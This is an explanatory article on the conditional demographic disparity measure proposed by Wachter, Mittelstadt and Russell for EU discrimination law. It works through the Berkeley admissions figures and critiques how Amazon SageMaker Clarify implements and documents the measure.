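# The conditional demographic disparity measure and its adoption in Amazon SageMaker Clarify

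## The legal problem the measure was meant to solve

Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is a statistic for comparing how a decision system treats different groups among people who share some relevant feature, such as having applied to the same university department. It is meant to help expose discrimination by software that screens job applicants, sets credit terms or makes similar decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it as standard statistical evidence for European discrimination cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, which circulated as a draft in 2020 and appeared in a journal in 2021. Amazon included a version of the measure in SageMaker Clarify, a service it launched in December 2020 to test machine-learning systems for bias.

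Sandra Wachter is a law scholar and Brent Mittelstadt is an ethicist, both at the Oxford Internet Institute. Their co-author Chris Russell is a computer scientist, then at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Surrey. Most of their paper is about what a person must show in a European court to prove discrimination, and why the many fairness statistics that computer scientists had devised fit that procedure badly.

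### How a claim of indirect discrimination runs

EU law forbids both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. A standard example is a minimum height for airline pilots, which excludes more women than men. Wachter and colleagues expect most automated discrimination to be indirect, because software rarely needs to use sex or ethnicity openly when other data can stand in for them.

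A claimant starts by identifying the contested rule and how widely it applies, because that determines which people the statistics should cover. In *Voss* (2007) the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule in dispute applied to all of Germany. It is much harder to determine how widely an online company's rule applies. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a job advertised by Amazon, where the relevant population could be everyone in the world who might see the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the applicants with the minimum qualifications.

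The claimant then needs two groups to compare and must persuade the court that their situations are similar. A case can fail early at this step. In *Maniero* (2018), a man with a foreign law degree challenged a German scholarship open only to people who had passed the German state law examination. The Court wanted a concrete comparison between ethnic groups and found no evidence that the requirement disadvantaged any one of them more than the others.

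The claimant must next show a particular disadvantage. The harm to each person may be small if it affects enough members of the protected group, and the claimant can prove it with statistics, circumstantial evidence or common sense. If the proof is convincing, it establishes prima facie discrimination, and the burden of proof shifts to the accused party. A court may also shift the burden if that party refuses to hand over relevant information.

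The accused party can now either deny that the protected characteristic has any causal link to the outcome, or admit the disparity and justify it objectively by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim through necessary and proportionate means. *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986) concerned a German department store that excluded part-time staff from its pension scheme. The exclusion could be lawful, even if it affected far more women than men, provided that it met a real business need through appropriate and necessary means.

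### Contextual equality

Judges settle almost all of these points on the facts of each case, a practice that Wachter and colleagues call "contextual equality". The law leaves them this room deliberately. Four EU directives set general duties, each member state writes them into its own law, and national courts have wide freedom in applying them. The Court of Justice has asked whether a rule affects "considerably more" or "far more" women than men, but it has seldom put a number on either phrase, and the numbers it has used have been high. It accepted cases in which women made up 80%, 87% and 87.9% of the people affected, while one of its advocates general, who advise the judges, thought 60% would probably fall well short. A smaller gap may suffice if it has persisted for years. American regulators, by contrast, have since 1978 had a rule of thumb that a programmer can code in a line. They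 treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, and arguably should not be. A program needs a fixed population, comparison and threshold, and European law does not set these in advance. Someone would therefore have to choose them, usually the company running the system, which could pick from dozens of fairness statistics one that it passes. Wachter and colleagues argue that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make these choices.

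"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. It supports using software to compute and report evidence of disparity automatically, as an "early warning system", but argues that humans should judge whether the disparity is unlawful discrimination. It also concedes that new legislation could change matters. An EU law with fixed thresholds would remove much of the obstacle to automation, though not the worry about who sets the thresholds.

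### Why intuition fails with algorithms

European judges have used few statistics because the disadvantage was obvious in most of their cases. In *Schnorbus* (2000), a German rule favoured job applicants who had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the Court needed no figures to see that the rule disadvantaged women.

Wachter and colleagues argue that algorithms make discrimination harder to notice, first of all for the victim. An employee can see which colleagues are promoted, and a shopper can compare prices on a shelf. But if a filter discards an applicant's CV, the applicant may never learn that the filter existed or who got through it, and so may never bring a claim.

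Algorithmic discrimination is also hard for judges to assess. They know that part-time workers have mostly been women and that income differs between the sexes, but they have no similar intuition about what a pattern of clicks or Facebook likes reveals about a person. In a Hungarian housing case, the judges could separate a large public scheme into individual policies and test each one, but a complex machine-learning model may not divide into parts that can be tested this way. The company also usually holds the data. In two employment cases, *Kelly* (2011) and *Meister* (2012), the Court held that the other side did not have to release personal data about rival candidates to help a claimant prove discrimination.

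This argument is based on how such systems work, without a count of cases that courts have missed, but it is plausible. A statistician with access to a biased model's recorded inputs and outputs can find the bias even if no victim noticed it, but must first decide which statistic to compute.

### The "best approach" in *Seymour-Smith*

Wachter and colleagues draw on the European Court of Justice's 1999 judgment in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith*. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez had each lost a job in 1991 after about fifteen months. British law then allowed employees to complain of unfair dismissal only after two years of continuous employment, and they argued that fewer women than men could meet that requirement.

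The Court, crediting the British government with the point, said the "best approach" to such figures is for a judge to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. The raw numbers of people affected are not enough, since they depend on how many men and women work. Wachter and colleagues use the phrase "gold standard" for the Court's comparison.

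In 1985, when the two-year rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The applicants argued that any gap beyond a minimal one should count, the British government argued for a marked gap, and the European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance. The European Court of Justice asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could comply, and remarked that these figures did not appear, on their face, to show that. The paper overstates this remark by presenting it as a ruling that the requirement did not discriminate. The Court left that finding to the British judges.

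However, it discussed only the people who qualified. By subtraction, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women did not. The gap sounds modest when described as women qualifying about nine-tenths as often as men, but larger when described as women failing to qualify nearly 1.4 times as often.

In other cases, the Court looked only at the disadvantaged group. In *Gerster v Freistaat Bayern*, the European Court of Justice (1997) considered civil service rules that counted a half-time Bavarian tax official's years of service at only two-thirds of their length towards promotion. Women made up 87% of part-time staff, and the Court inferred discrimination from that figure alone, unless Bavaria could justify the rule. It did not compare the figure with the share of women among full-time staff. Wachter and colleagues find that the Court also looked only at the disadvantaged group in *Bilka*, even though the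 company had pointed out that women received 81.3% of its pensions while making up only 72% of its workforce.

They cite both judgments as evidence that the Court does not follow its own standard, but both came before *Seymour-Smith*, which weakens the charge. Their later examples are stronger, such as *Maniero*, where the Court never examined the ethnic make-up of the people who could and could not apply for the scholarship.

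Both the rejected and the hired applicants need to be examined, because a firm could reject applicants of every ethnicity and both sexes at similar rates yet hire only white men. Nothing about the mixed group of rejected applicants would look suspicious, but the pattern would be clear from the list of people hired.

### Two tests, and what they do to minorities

To compare the tests that courts have used, Wachter and colleagues sort everyone whom a rule affects by outcome. The advantaged group is everyone who received the good outcome, and the disadvantaged group everyone who did not, whatever their sex or ethnicity. Two proportions then describe the result:

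- A is the protected group's share of the advantaged group.
- D is the protected group's share of the disadvantaged group.

Suppose a bank grants 100 loans, 30 of them to women, and refuses another 100 applicants, 45 of them women. Then women's share of the accepted applicants (A) is 30%, and their share of the refused applicants (D) is 45%.

Demographic disparity exists when D is greater than A, as in the bank example. Wachter and colleagues also describe a test they call negative dominance, which is met only when D > 50% > A, so that the protected group is a majority of the disadvantaged and a minority of the advantaged. The bank does not meet this test. No court has adopted negative dominance under that name; Wachter and colleagues infer it from the wording of judgments about rules that affect "far more women than men". They add that courts have typically looked for a majority of 80% or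 90% rather than a bare majority.

The protected group's share of everyone affected, P, always lies between A and D because it is a weighted average of the two. If women are half the workforce and D exceeds A, then D must be above 50% and A below it, so the two tests give the same answer. The early European cases were about sex, with groups of roughly equal size, so the choice of test made little difference. The choice can matter a great deal when P is far from 50%, sometimes in the employer's favour. Taken at face value, the *Bilka* figures put A at 81.3% and P at 72%, which means no demographic disparity against women, although this compares the firm's pensioners with its current staff.

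Small minorities fare worst under negative dominance. In the paper's example, Company B has 100 white and 10 black employees and makes a decision that disadvantages all 10 black employees. The tests can be compared by how many white employees the company would also have to disadvantage before each test stopped signalling a problem.

| White employees disadvantaged | D | A | Demographic disparity? | Negative dominance? |
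|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | yes | yes |
| 9 | 52.6% | 0% | yes | yes |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | yes | no |
| 50 | 16.7% | 0% | yes | no |
| 99 | 9.2% | 0% | yes | no |
| 100 | 9.1% | nobody left | no | no |

Suppose a decision harms all ten black employees at a company that also has 100 white employees. Negative dominance, which requires black employees to make up more than 50% of those harmed, disappears once the decision also harms ten white employees, or one in ten. If the threshold were 80%, harming three white employees would be enough to clear the company. Demographic disparity persists until the decision harms every white employee too.

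For D to pass 50%, the protected group must suffer the bad outcome at more than (1 − P)/P times the rate of everyone else. This factor is 1 for a group that is half the population and 10 in Company B, so the test gives less protection to smaller minorities. The paper's other example is a refusal to hire men with beards, which British law treats as a possible case of religious discrimination against Sikhs. The example assumes that 0.8% of men are Sikh, that all of these have beards, and that 37% of men overall have facial hair. Sikhs then make up about 2% of the men whom the rule excludes and none of those it admits. This is a clear demographic disparity, but 2% is far short of the majority that negative dominance requires.

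Negative dominance also allows a defence that Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer". Suppose women are 90% of the people a company rejects. If the company can justify analysing black, white and Asian women separately, and each subgroup is 30% of those rejected, none is a majority and the test for negative dominance is no longer met. The company has then used the language of intersectional discrimination, which exists to protect people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, to escape liability. This defence fails against demographic disparity because the subgroups' shares add up to the shares for all women, so if D exceeds A for women as a whole, it must exceed A for at least one subgroup.

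"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" therefore urges courts to prefer demographic disparity. It argues that judges can do so without new legislation, since the directives leave the choice of test open and the early sex cases need not bind later ones. A drawback of the test is that it registers any difference between D and A, however slight. It would have registered the gap between 77.4% and 68.9% that the Court thought unremarkable. Judges would still have to decide how large a difference is too large.

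## The measure as proposed in 2020 and 2021

Demographic disparity can arise without unequal treatment. If women apply more often than men to the university departments that reject most applicants, they will be over-represented among the rejected applicants even if every department treats men and women alike. Conditional demographic disparity accounts for this by comparing men and women within each department or other stratum (a subgroup of people who share the factor held fixed).

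### Earlier versions of the idea

Wachter and colleagues trace this method to a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied in 1973, and an associate dean feared a lawsuit. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures in *Science* in 1975 and found a significant bias against women in only four departments and against men in six. When they pooled the evidence from all departments, they found a bias against men.

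The textbook *Statistics*, by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, summarises the same case with a simpler calculation, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* sets out for six of the departments. The calculation estimates what the admission rates would have been if men and women had applied to each department in equal numbers. For men, one multiplies their admission rate in each department by that department's total number of applicants, adds up the results and divides by all 4,526 applicants. This gives 39% for men, and the same method gives 43% for women. Both rates use the same weights, so differences in where men and women applied do not affect the comparison.

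Computer scientists took up the idea when they began training software on past decisions that might be biased. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders objected to methods that forced a system to accept men and women at the same overall rate. In a standard dataset on incomes, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. If software equalised average pay, men would earn less than women for the same hours. The three researchers developed the argument in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), which Wachter and colleagues credit with first proposing the conditional test.

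The 2011 paper uses an imaginary university to separate explainable from "bad" discrimination. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science. Of 1,000 men, 200 apply to medicine and 800 to computer science. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 percentage points. If each programme had accepted both sexes at the average of its two rates, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, the gap would have been 12 points. The choice of programme explains those 12 points, and the other 10 are "bad" discrimination.

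Žliobaitė and colleagues added that equal rates within each programme are not enough. Suppose the university starts treating the sexes equally but keeps the old number of places, so that medicine accepts 17% of all its applicants and computer science 43%. The old bias against women has left medicine, their preferred subject, with a lower acceptance rate than it should have, and the overall gap is now nearly 16 points instead of 12. They call this effect redlining and guard against it with a second condition on each programme's overall acceptance rate. Wachter and colleagues kept only the condition of equal rates within each programme. A university that cut places in the subjects women prefer would therefore show no conditional disparity, as long as applicants were compared within each subject.

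Wachter and colleagues claim little novelty for their measure, which they say had been in use for more than 45 years. Their contribution was to argue that it fits the European Court of Justice's "gold standard" and to favor descriptive figures over pass/fail tests. A judge can use a test of statistical significance to see whether chance could plausibly explain a gap, but a company that makes millions of decisions will produce statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter. They wanted figures that would show a "semi-technical audience" how large the gap is, and they hoped to avoid a "battle of numbers" between experts.

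CDD also needs less data than many other fairness statistics. It requires only the decisions, each person's protected characteristic and the factor held fixed. Statistics that compare a system's errors across groups require a record of who should have been accepted, which often does not exist.

### Definition and proof

Wachter and colleagues calculate A and D, the protected group's shares of the people accepted and refused, separately for each stratum. Conditional demographic disparity exists if D is greater than A in any stratum. They reserve the name "conditional demographic parity" for the yes-or-no test from the 2013 article, and use "disparity" for a measure of how large the difference is. However, their formula, D > A, is also a yes-or-no condition, and they never define a single number for the size of the difference. Instead, they print the shares side by side. Subtracting A from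 D, as Amazon later did, gives a number that is positive when the protected group does worse.

In *Seymour-Smith* the Court compared the rates at which men and women met the rule, whereas A and D describe the makeup of the accepted and refused groups. An appendix to the paper connects the two approaches by proving that if A equals D in a stratum, the protected group and everyone else in that stratum have the same acceptance rate.

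Suppose a company accepts b black and w white applicants from a stratum, and refuses b′ black and w′ white applicants. The proof takes four steps:

1. Zero disparity means that b / (b + w) = b′ / (b′ + w′).
2. Turning both fractions upside down gives 1 + w/b = 1 + w′/b′.
3. It follows that w/b = w′/b′, which rearranges to b′/b = w′/w.
4. Adding 1 to both sides and turning the fractions upside down again gives b / (b + b′) = w / (w + w′).

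The left side of the last line is the acceptance rate of black applicants, and the right side is that of white applicants. The proof assumes that the company accepted at least one black applicant and refused at least one. The measure is also undefined in a stratum where everyone is accepted, because no share can be calculated when there are no refused people, even though everyone is treated equally.

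Wachter and colleagues use the proof to argue that CDD meets the legal standard. They imagine a decision-maker who ranks the black and white applicants in each stratum separately, by some appropriate criterion, and accepts the same top percentage of each. They say this procedure "clearly satisfies the legal requirements", and the proof shows that any system with zero conditional disparity produces the same acceptance rates as such a procedure. The mathematics is sound, but the legal claim holds only if the factor that defines the strata is a legitimate reason for treating people differently.

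### The Berkeley figures

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the measure with the six Berkeley departments whose figures are public. The table gives the departments' counts, and the women's shares and disparity calculated from them.

| Department | Men admitted | Men rejected | Women admitted | Women rejected | Women's share of rejected (D) | Women's share of admitted (A) | Disparity (D − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
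| A | 512 | 313 | 89 | 19 | 5.7% | 14.8% | −0.091 |
| B | 313 | 207 | 17 | 8 | 3.7% | 5.2% | −0.014 |
| C | 120 | 205 | 202 | 391 | 65.6% | 62.7% | +0.029 |
| D | 138 | 279 | 131 | 244 | 46.7% | 48.7% | −0.020 |
| E | 53 | 138 | 94 | 299 | 68.4% | 63.9% | +0.045 |
| F | 22 | 351 | 24 | 317 | 47.5% | 52.2% | −0.047 |
| All six | 1,158 | 1,493 | 557 | 1,278 | 46.1% | 32.5% | +0.136 |

Across the six departments combined, women are 46.1% of rejected applicants and 32.5% of those admitted, which is a demographic disparity of 0.136 against them. Because 46.1% is less than half, this would not meet the test of negative dominance. Within individual departments, the disparity against women is never more than 0.045, and in four of the six it is in their favour.

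Wachter and colleagues then follow the textbook and average women's shares across departments, weighting each department by its number of applicants. The average is 39.8% of the rejected and 41.8% of the admitted, which the paper rounds to 40% and 42%. The conditional disparity is the difference, −0.020, a slight advantage for women.

One count in the table is probably a misprint. The textbook's figures give department B 560 male applicants and an admission rate of 63%, which implies that about 353 men were admitted rather than 313. Correcting the count changes the overall disparity to 0.144 and the weighted average to −0.019, but doesn't change the conclusion.

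This is a well-known example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are divided into groups. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, while department F admitted only 6%. About half of the men applied to A or B, but only 7% of the women did. The women's overall admission rate was low mainly because they applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The reversal is incomplete because women still had slightly lower admission rates than men in departments C and E.

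The average also depends heavily on department A, without which the weighted disparity would be about −0.001, or practically zero. Department A admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male ones. If both sexes had had the same chance of admission, a gap that large would arise only about once in 30,000 times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for A, although Wachter and colleagues attribute the differences between departments to it and note that the largest occurs in A, where few women applied. The cause is not clear from the figures, but it could be that the women who applied there were unusually well qualified. With a gap this large in one department, a judge would want to see the separate departments as well as the average.

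### Why the size of the disparity depends on the size of the group

The proof in the appendix covers only the case of zero disparity. When the disparity is not zero, its size depends on more than how differently the two groups are treated. This can be worked out from the definitions. Let p be the protected group's share of all the people affected and r the overall acceptance rate. Let f be the acceptance rate of the protected group, and g that of everyone else. Then:

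- A = pf / r, because pf is the fraction of all people who are both protected and accepted.
- D = p(1 − f) / (1 − r), by the same reasoning for those refused.
- Subtracting gives D − A = p(r − f) / [r(1 − r)].
- The overall rate r is the weighted average pf + (1 − p)g, so r − f = (1 − p)(g − f).

Putting these together:

**D − A = [p(1 − p) / r(1 − r)] × (g − f)**

The last factor, g − f, is the acceptance-rate gap, which is the accepted fraction of everyone else minus that of the protected group. The disparity is zero exactly when this gap is zero, whatever the size of the group. Otherwise, the first factor enlarges or reduces the gap. This factor gets smaller as the protected group becomes a smaller minority, and larger as the overall acceptance rate approaches 0% or 100%.

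Both effects appear in the Berkeley figures. In department A, where women were only 12% of applicants, their 20-point advantage in admission rates gives a disparity of −0.091. In department F, women were nearly half the applicants and almost everyone was rejected. Their advantage was only about one point, yet the disparity is −0.047, more than half as large as in A.

The effect is extreme in the example of the employer who refuses to hire men with beards. Of every 1,000 men, the ban excludes 370, including all 8 Sikhs. The employer accepts no Sikhs and 63.5% of the other men, a gap of 63.5 percentage points. Yet the disparity is only 0.022, because Sikhs are 2.2% of the men refused (the paper gives 1.9%, an arithmetic error). No rule that rejected 370 of these men could produce a larger disparity against Sikhs. If women were half the applicants and the overall acceptance rate were the same,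 a gap of two percentage points between the acceptance rates of men and women would produce the same disparity.

Wachter and colleagues reject negative dominance because it gives minorities less protection "precisely because they are minorities". Demographic disparity avoids this problem if a court asks only whether the protected group did worse, but not if the court asks how much worse and applies the same threshold to every group. A threshold of 0.05, for example, would flag a modest disadvantage to women but not the total exclusion of Sikhs.

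Wachter and colleagues could reply that they propose no such threshold and deliberately keep the separate shares. A judge who read that Sikhs were 2.2% of the men refused and 0% of those accepted would easily see that no Sikh men were accepted. Anyone who also knew the overall acceptance rate could work out the rate for each group. This is a good answer for a single stratum, but a weaker one for the averaged figures, such as the 40% and 42% for Berkeley, from which nobody could recover the acceptance rates. Since Wachter and colleagues chose descriptive figures to convey the size of a disparity, reporting acceptance rates too, as the textbook did, would have helped.

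### Limits the authors acknowledge

Wachter and colleagues warn that the usefulness of CDD "should not be overstated". The measure cannot establish that a disparity is illegal, and courts would still have to set the threshold and choose the factors to hold fixed.

That last choice can decide a case. A rule that excluded every part-time worker from a pension, much like the one in *Bilka*, would treat the sexes unequally across the whole workforce. The inequality would vanish if the court held working hours fixed, because men and women who worked the same hours would fare equally. Žliobaitė and colleagues had a similar problem with their income data. Much of the gap between men and women disappeared when they held family relationship fixed, but its categories included "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. They concluded that the law or outside experts must determine which factors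 count as explanations.

Searching through many strata also produces false alarms, because even a fair system will appear biased in some of them by chance. The more combinations of factors an investigator tries, the more false alarms there will be. Wachter and colleagues recommend examining one group in isolation only when there was convincing reason to suspect bias against it before anyone looked at the statistics. Otherwise they prefer a combined figure, like the Berkeley average.

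Calculating CDD requires knowing or inferring who belongs to the protected group. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal implicitly calls for organisations to collect and hold some data on characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, and that this is not "a neutral request".

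## How Amazon built the measure into Clarify

Amazon had CDD in a commercial product about nine months after the paper first circulated. Wachter and colleagues dated their draft 3 March 2020, and Amazon announced Clarify in a conference keynote on 8 December, according to TechTarget's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify aims to mitigate bias in machine learning*. The Oxford Internet Institute first reported the adoption on 19 December, in *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2020), and issued a full press release under the same title on 21 April 2021. The journal version of the paper came out in July. In August, Hardt, Chen and colleagues described the product at KDD, a data mining conference, in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), which cited the March 2020 draft as the source of the measure.

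The idea reached Amazon through Sanjiv Das, a professor of finance and data science at Santa Clara University who also worked for the company as an "Amazon Scholar". Das came across the draft while reviewing the literature for the team that developed Clarify, according to *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*, an undated article on Amazon Science, the company's research site. He called CDD "my favorite metric in the product".

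The same article describes Chris Russell, one of the paper's three authors, as "now an Amazon senior applied scientist". The public record contains no sign that Russell brought the measure to Amazon. The Oxford press release of April 2021 still listed Russell as a research associate at Oxford and a group leader at the Alan Turing Institute. The KDD paper has 21 authors, and Russell is neither among them nor among the people it thanks. Amazon's research site lists Russell as a co-author of *Leveling down in computer vision* (2022), by Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues. In *Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy appointed* (2023), Russell announced a move from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to a post at Oxford from September 2023. None of these sources gives the date Russell joined Amazon.

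Amazon built the bias detection toolkit, and the Oxford paper supplied one of its measures. The University of Oxford sometimes claimed too much credit. Its page *Making fairer decisions*, which introduces a video by Wachter and Das, describes a bias detection "toolkit" developed at Oxford.

### A menu of metrics

Clarify is part of SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building, training and running machine-learning models. It calculates statistics that compare how different groups fare in a dataset or a model's predictions, and it estimates how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to those predictions. Developers can run it on their data before training a model, on the finished model, and at regular intervals once the model is in use. When Hardt and colleagues computed the bias metrics for a model's predictions on a million records, the job took 14 minutes and cost 13 cents.

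The team considered offering only a few metrics to avoid overwhelming users, but decided that the right metric depends on the application and that customers in different industries would need different ones. There is also a mathematical reason not to choose a single standard. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* notes that no model can satisfy all the notions of fairness behind these metrics at the same time.

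AWS gave CDD little prominence when it introduced Clarify's metrics. The launch announcement, *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Detects Bias and Increases the Transparency of Machine Learning*, did not include CDD among its four examples of bias metrics. A later AWS guide, *Learn how Amazon SageMaker Clarify helps detect bias*, counted 21 metrics, classed both versions of CDD as "advanced" and recommended starting with five simpler metrics.

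Clarify made CDD widely available as one of many fairness metrics. Offering a range of metrics makes sense for a product whose customers also predict fraud and rank search results. However, Wachter and colleagues had proposed CDD as a common standard, partly because a company with dozens of fairness statistics to choose from could pick one that it passes.

### The calculation

To calculate CDD, a developer supplies a table with one row per person and identifies three columns:

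- the protected characteristic, which Clarify calls a "facet", and the value that marks the protected group;
- the outcome, and the value that counts as favourable;
- the factor to hold fixed, which Clarify calls the "group_variable".

Amazon published the software for the bias metrics as open-source code. In Amazon's code, the function for CDD treats each value of the group variable as a stratum. It finds the protected group's share of the people refused (D) and of the people accepted (A) in each stratum, and subtracts A from D. It then averages the results, giving each stratum a weight equal to its number of people:

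**CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − Aᵢ)**

Here n is the total number of people, nᵢ is the number in stratum i, and Σ means adding up over all the strata.

In the imaginary university of Žliobaitė and colleagues, medicine rejects 680 women and 150 men and accepts 120 women and 50 men. Women are 81.9% of those it rejects and 70.6% of those it accepts, a disparity of 0.113. In computer science, women are 22.8% of those rejected and 16.3% of those accepted, a disparity of 0.065. Each programme has 1,000 applicants, so CDD is the simple average of the two disparities, 0.089. Both programmes accept women at a rate ten percentage points below men's, but none of these values is 0.10 because the size of a disparity also depends on the group's size and the overall acceptance rate.

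For the Berkeley departments, Amazon's formula gives −0.020, which is exactly the difference between the two average shares that Wachter and colleagues printed. Users see only this difference, although Wachter and colleagues had wanted judges to see both shares.

Clarify has two versions of the metric. CDDL uses the outcomes recorded in the data, which programmers call labels, and CDDPL uses the outcomes a model predicts. If the recorded outcomes are past hiring decisions, CDDL can reveal bias in those decisions. If they are facts about people, such as their incomes, CDDL measures a difference between groups that doesn't necessarily result from unfair treatment. CDDPL is usually closer to what a court would examine if the company acts on the predictions.

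Comparing the two values can mislead a developer who wants to see whether a model has added to the bias in its data. In AWS's guide, the data record high incomes for 11.4% of women and 31.4% of men, while a model predicts them for 4.5% of women and 13.7% of men. The acceptance-rate gap, which Clarify calls DPL for recorded outcomes and DPPL for predictions, falls from 0.20 to 0.092. Demographic disparity without strata, calculated from these rates and women's 32.4% share of the data, falls only from 0.23 to 0.21. This is because the model gives the favourable outcome to only 11% of people, compared with 25% in the data, and a lower acceptance rate magnifies the disparity.

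### The German Credit example

Hardt and colleagues demonstrate Clarify on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applications, with each applicant labeled a good or bad risk. They make foreign workers the protected group. They use one indicator of housing status as the group variable but do not explain why housing should be held fixed.

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DPL | acceptance-rate gap, recorded outcomes | −0.055 |
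| CDDL | conditional demographic disparity, recorded outcomes | −0.0086 |
| DPPL | acceptance-rate gap, predictions | 0.27 |
| CDDPL | conditional demographic disparity, predictions | 0.045 |
| Disparate impact | foreign workers' predicted acceptance rate divided by everyone else's | 0.73 |

A gap of 0.27 and a ratio of 0.73 together imply that the model accepted about 73% of foreign workers and nearly all other applicants. The recorded outcomes do not justify this difference, since foreign workers were slightly more likely than other applicants to be good risks. A ratio of 0.73 would also fail the American four-fifths rule.

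Housing explained none of the gap, even though DPPL was 0.27 and CDDPL was only 0.045. Without any strata, the disparity was about 0.04, as foreign workers were 100% of those refused and about 96% of those accepted. It was small because foreign workers were about 97% of the people in the data, so they were bound to be nearly all of both groups. It was also about as large as it could be, because no model with the same overall acceptance rate could have favoured the other applicants more.

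Hardt and colleagues give a sensible reading of the results, but they do not use or comment on either CDD value. They start with the disparate impact ratio, trace the gap to differences in the model's errors, and recommend correcting it before the model goes into use.

The example also includes very few domestic workers. If the model's test data contained 200 applications, for instance, only about six would have come from them. In its launch post, AWS analysed the same dataset with domestic workers as the protected group and reported a DPL of −0.214. Clarify subtracts the protected group's rate from everyone else's, so the negative value means that domestic workers had the better record, by 21 percentage points. AWS interpreted it the other way round. In the KDD example, domestic workers had the worse record, by 5.5 points. The two analyses probably used different portions of the data, and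 a few people can easily produce a difference of that size.

### Disparities that cancel out

Wachter and colleagues count a disparity in any stratum, but Amazon's function returns only the weighted average, so a disparity against the protected group in one stratum can cancel a disparity in its favour in another. For example, a developer might examine a company's treatment of women among 900 white and 100 black applicants, with ethnicity as the group variable. A disparity of 0.27 against black women and one of 0.03 in favour of white women would give a CDD of zero.

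Wachter said in the Oxford press release that she was "particularly proud" that the test could detect intersectional discrimination. Clarify can do this if the developer creates a column that marks black women as the protected group. But a developer who puts sex in one field and ethnicity in the other may get a score of zero even when there is a disparity against black women.

Wachter and colleagues used the average before Amazon did, but they printed it below a table of the separate departments, so readers could also see the differences between departments that an average hides.

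Amazon's accounts of Berkeley admissions differ on how women fared in each department. Hardt and colleagues write that women had a higher admission rate in every department, but women had the lower rate in departments C and E. Das told Amazon Science that women did better in "almost every department", which is closer, and AWS's guide describes a "similar or higher rate" for women. The average of −0.020 is compatible with all three descriptions.

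### Strata where everyone has the same outcome

If a stratum contains no accepted people, A is undefined, but Amazon's code sets it to zero. If a department rejects all 100 of its applicants, 60 of them women, D is 60% and A becomes 0%, so the department contributes a disparity of +0.6 against women even though it treated both sexes identically. If the developer makes men the protected group, the same department contributes +0.4 against men.

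The error has the opposite sign when everyone in a stratum is accepted. D then becomes zero, and a department that admitted 60 women and 40 men would score −0.6, which looks like a strong preference for women. This could hide real discrimination in other strata.

The problem gets worse as the strata get smaller, since the people in a small stratum are more likely to all have the same outcome. At the extreme, the group variable has a different value for every person, as exact income might. Each rejected woman then scores +1, each accepted woman −1 and each man 0. A company with equal numbers of male and female applicants would have a CDD of 0.3 if it accepted 20% of each, and −0.3 if it accepted 80% of each.

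The function stops with an error message if the whole dataset contains no accepted people or no rejected people, but it does not make the same check within each stratum. When everyone in a stratum receives the same outcome, the function sets the missing share to zero. Setting the disparity to zero instead would have fixed the problem, because all groups in that stratum have equal acceptance rates. The function's notes specify a categorical column, which should discourage the use of exact incomes, but the function does not check how many people each stratum contains.

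### Errors in the documentation

The product's manual contains a different mistake. In AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, the formula for the whole dataset correctly subtracts the protected group's share of acceptances from its share of rejections. The formula for a stratum, however, leaves out the protected group and subtracts the stratum's share of all acceptances from its share of all rejections. For Berkeley, this would compare department A's share of the university's rejections with its share of admissions, which would measure how selective the department was rather than how it treated women.

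With the published Berkeley counts, the manual's formula gives −0.007 instead of −0.020, and the result is the same whether the protected group is women or men. Clarify's code is correct on this point, so the mistake does not affect its results. It would affect anyone who implemented the measure from the manual or used the manual to explain a result to a court. AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, documents a formula of the same form.

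AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* repeats the omission and also mistakenly divides the number of predicted rejections in a stratum by the total number of recorded rejections.

The manual's explanation in words is also wrong. Women made up 46% of Berkeley's rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, which AWS describes as women's rejection rate exceeding their acceptance rate. The six departments rejected 70% of women and 56% of men, so both sexes were rejected more often than admitted, and both would suffer a disparity by AWS's description.

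### Who chooses the factor and the threshold

In Clarify, the developer rather than a judge or regulator decides which factor may explain a disparity, and does so by entering a column name. AWS's *Parameters to Monitor Bias Drift* describes the group variable as optional and allows only one column, so a developer who wanted to hold both department and qualifications fixed would first have to combine them into one column. The function does not prevent a developer from choosing a column that makes a disparity disappear, such as working hours in a case like *Bilka*.

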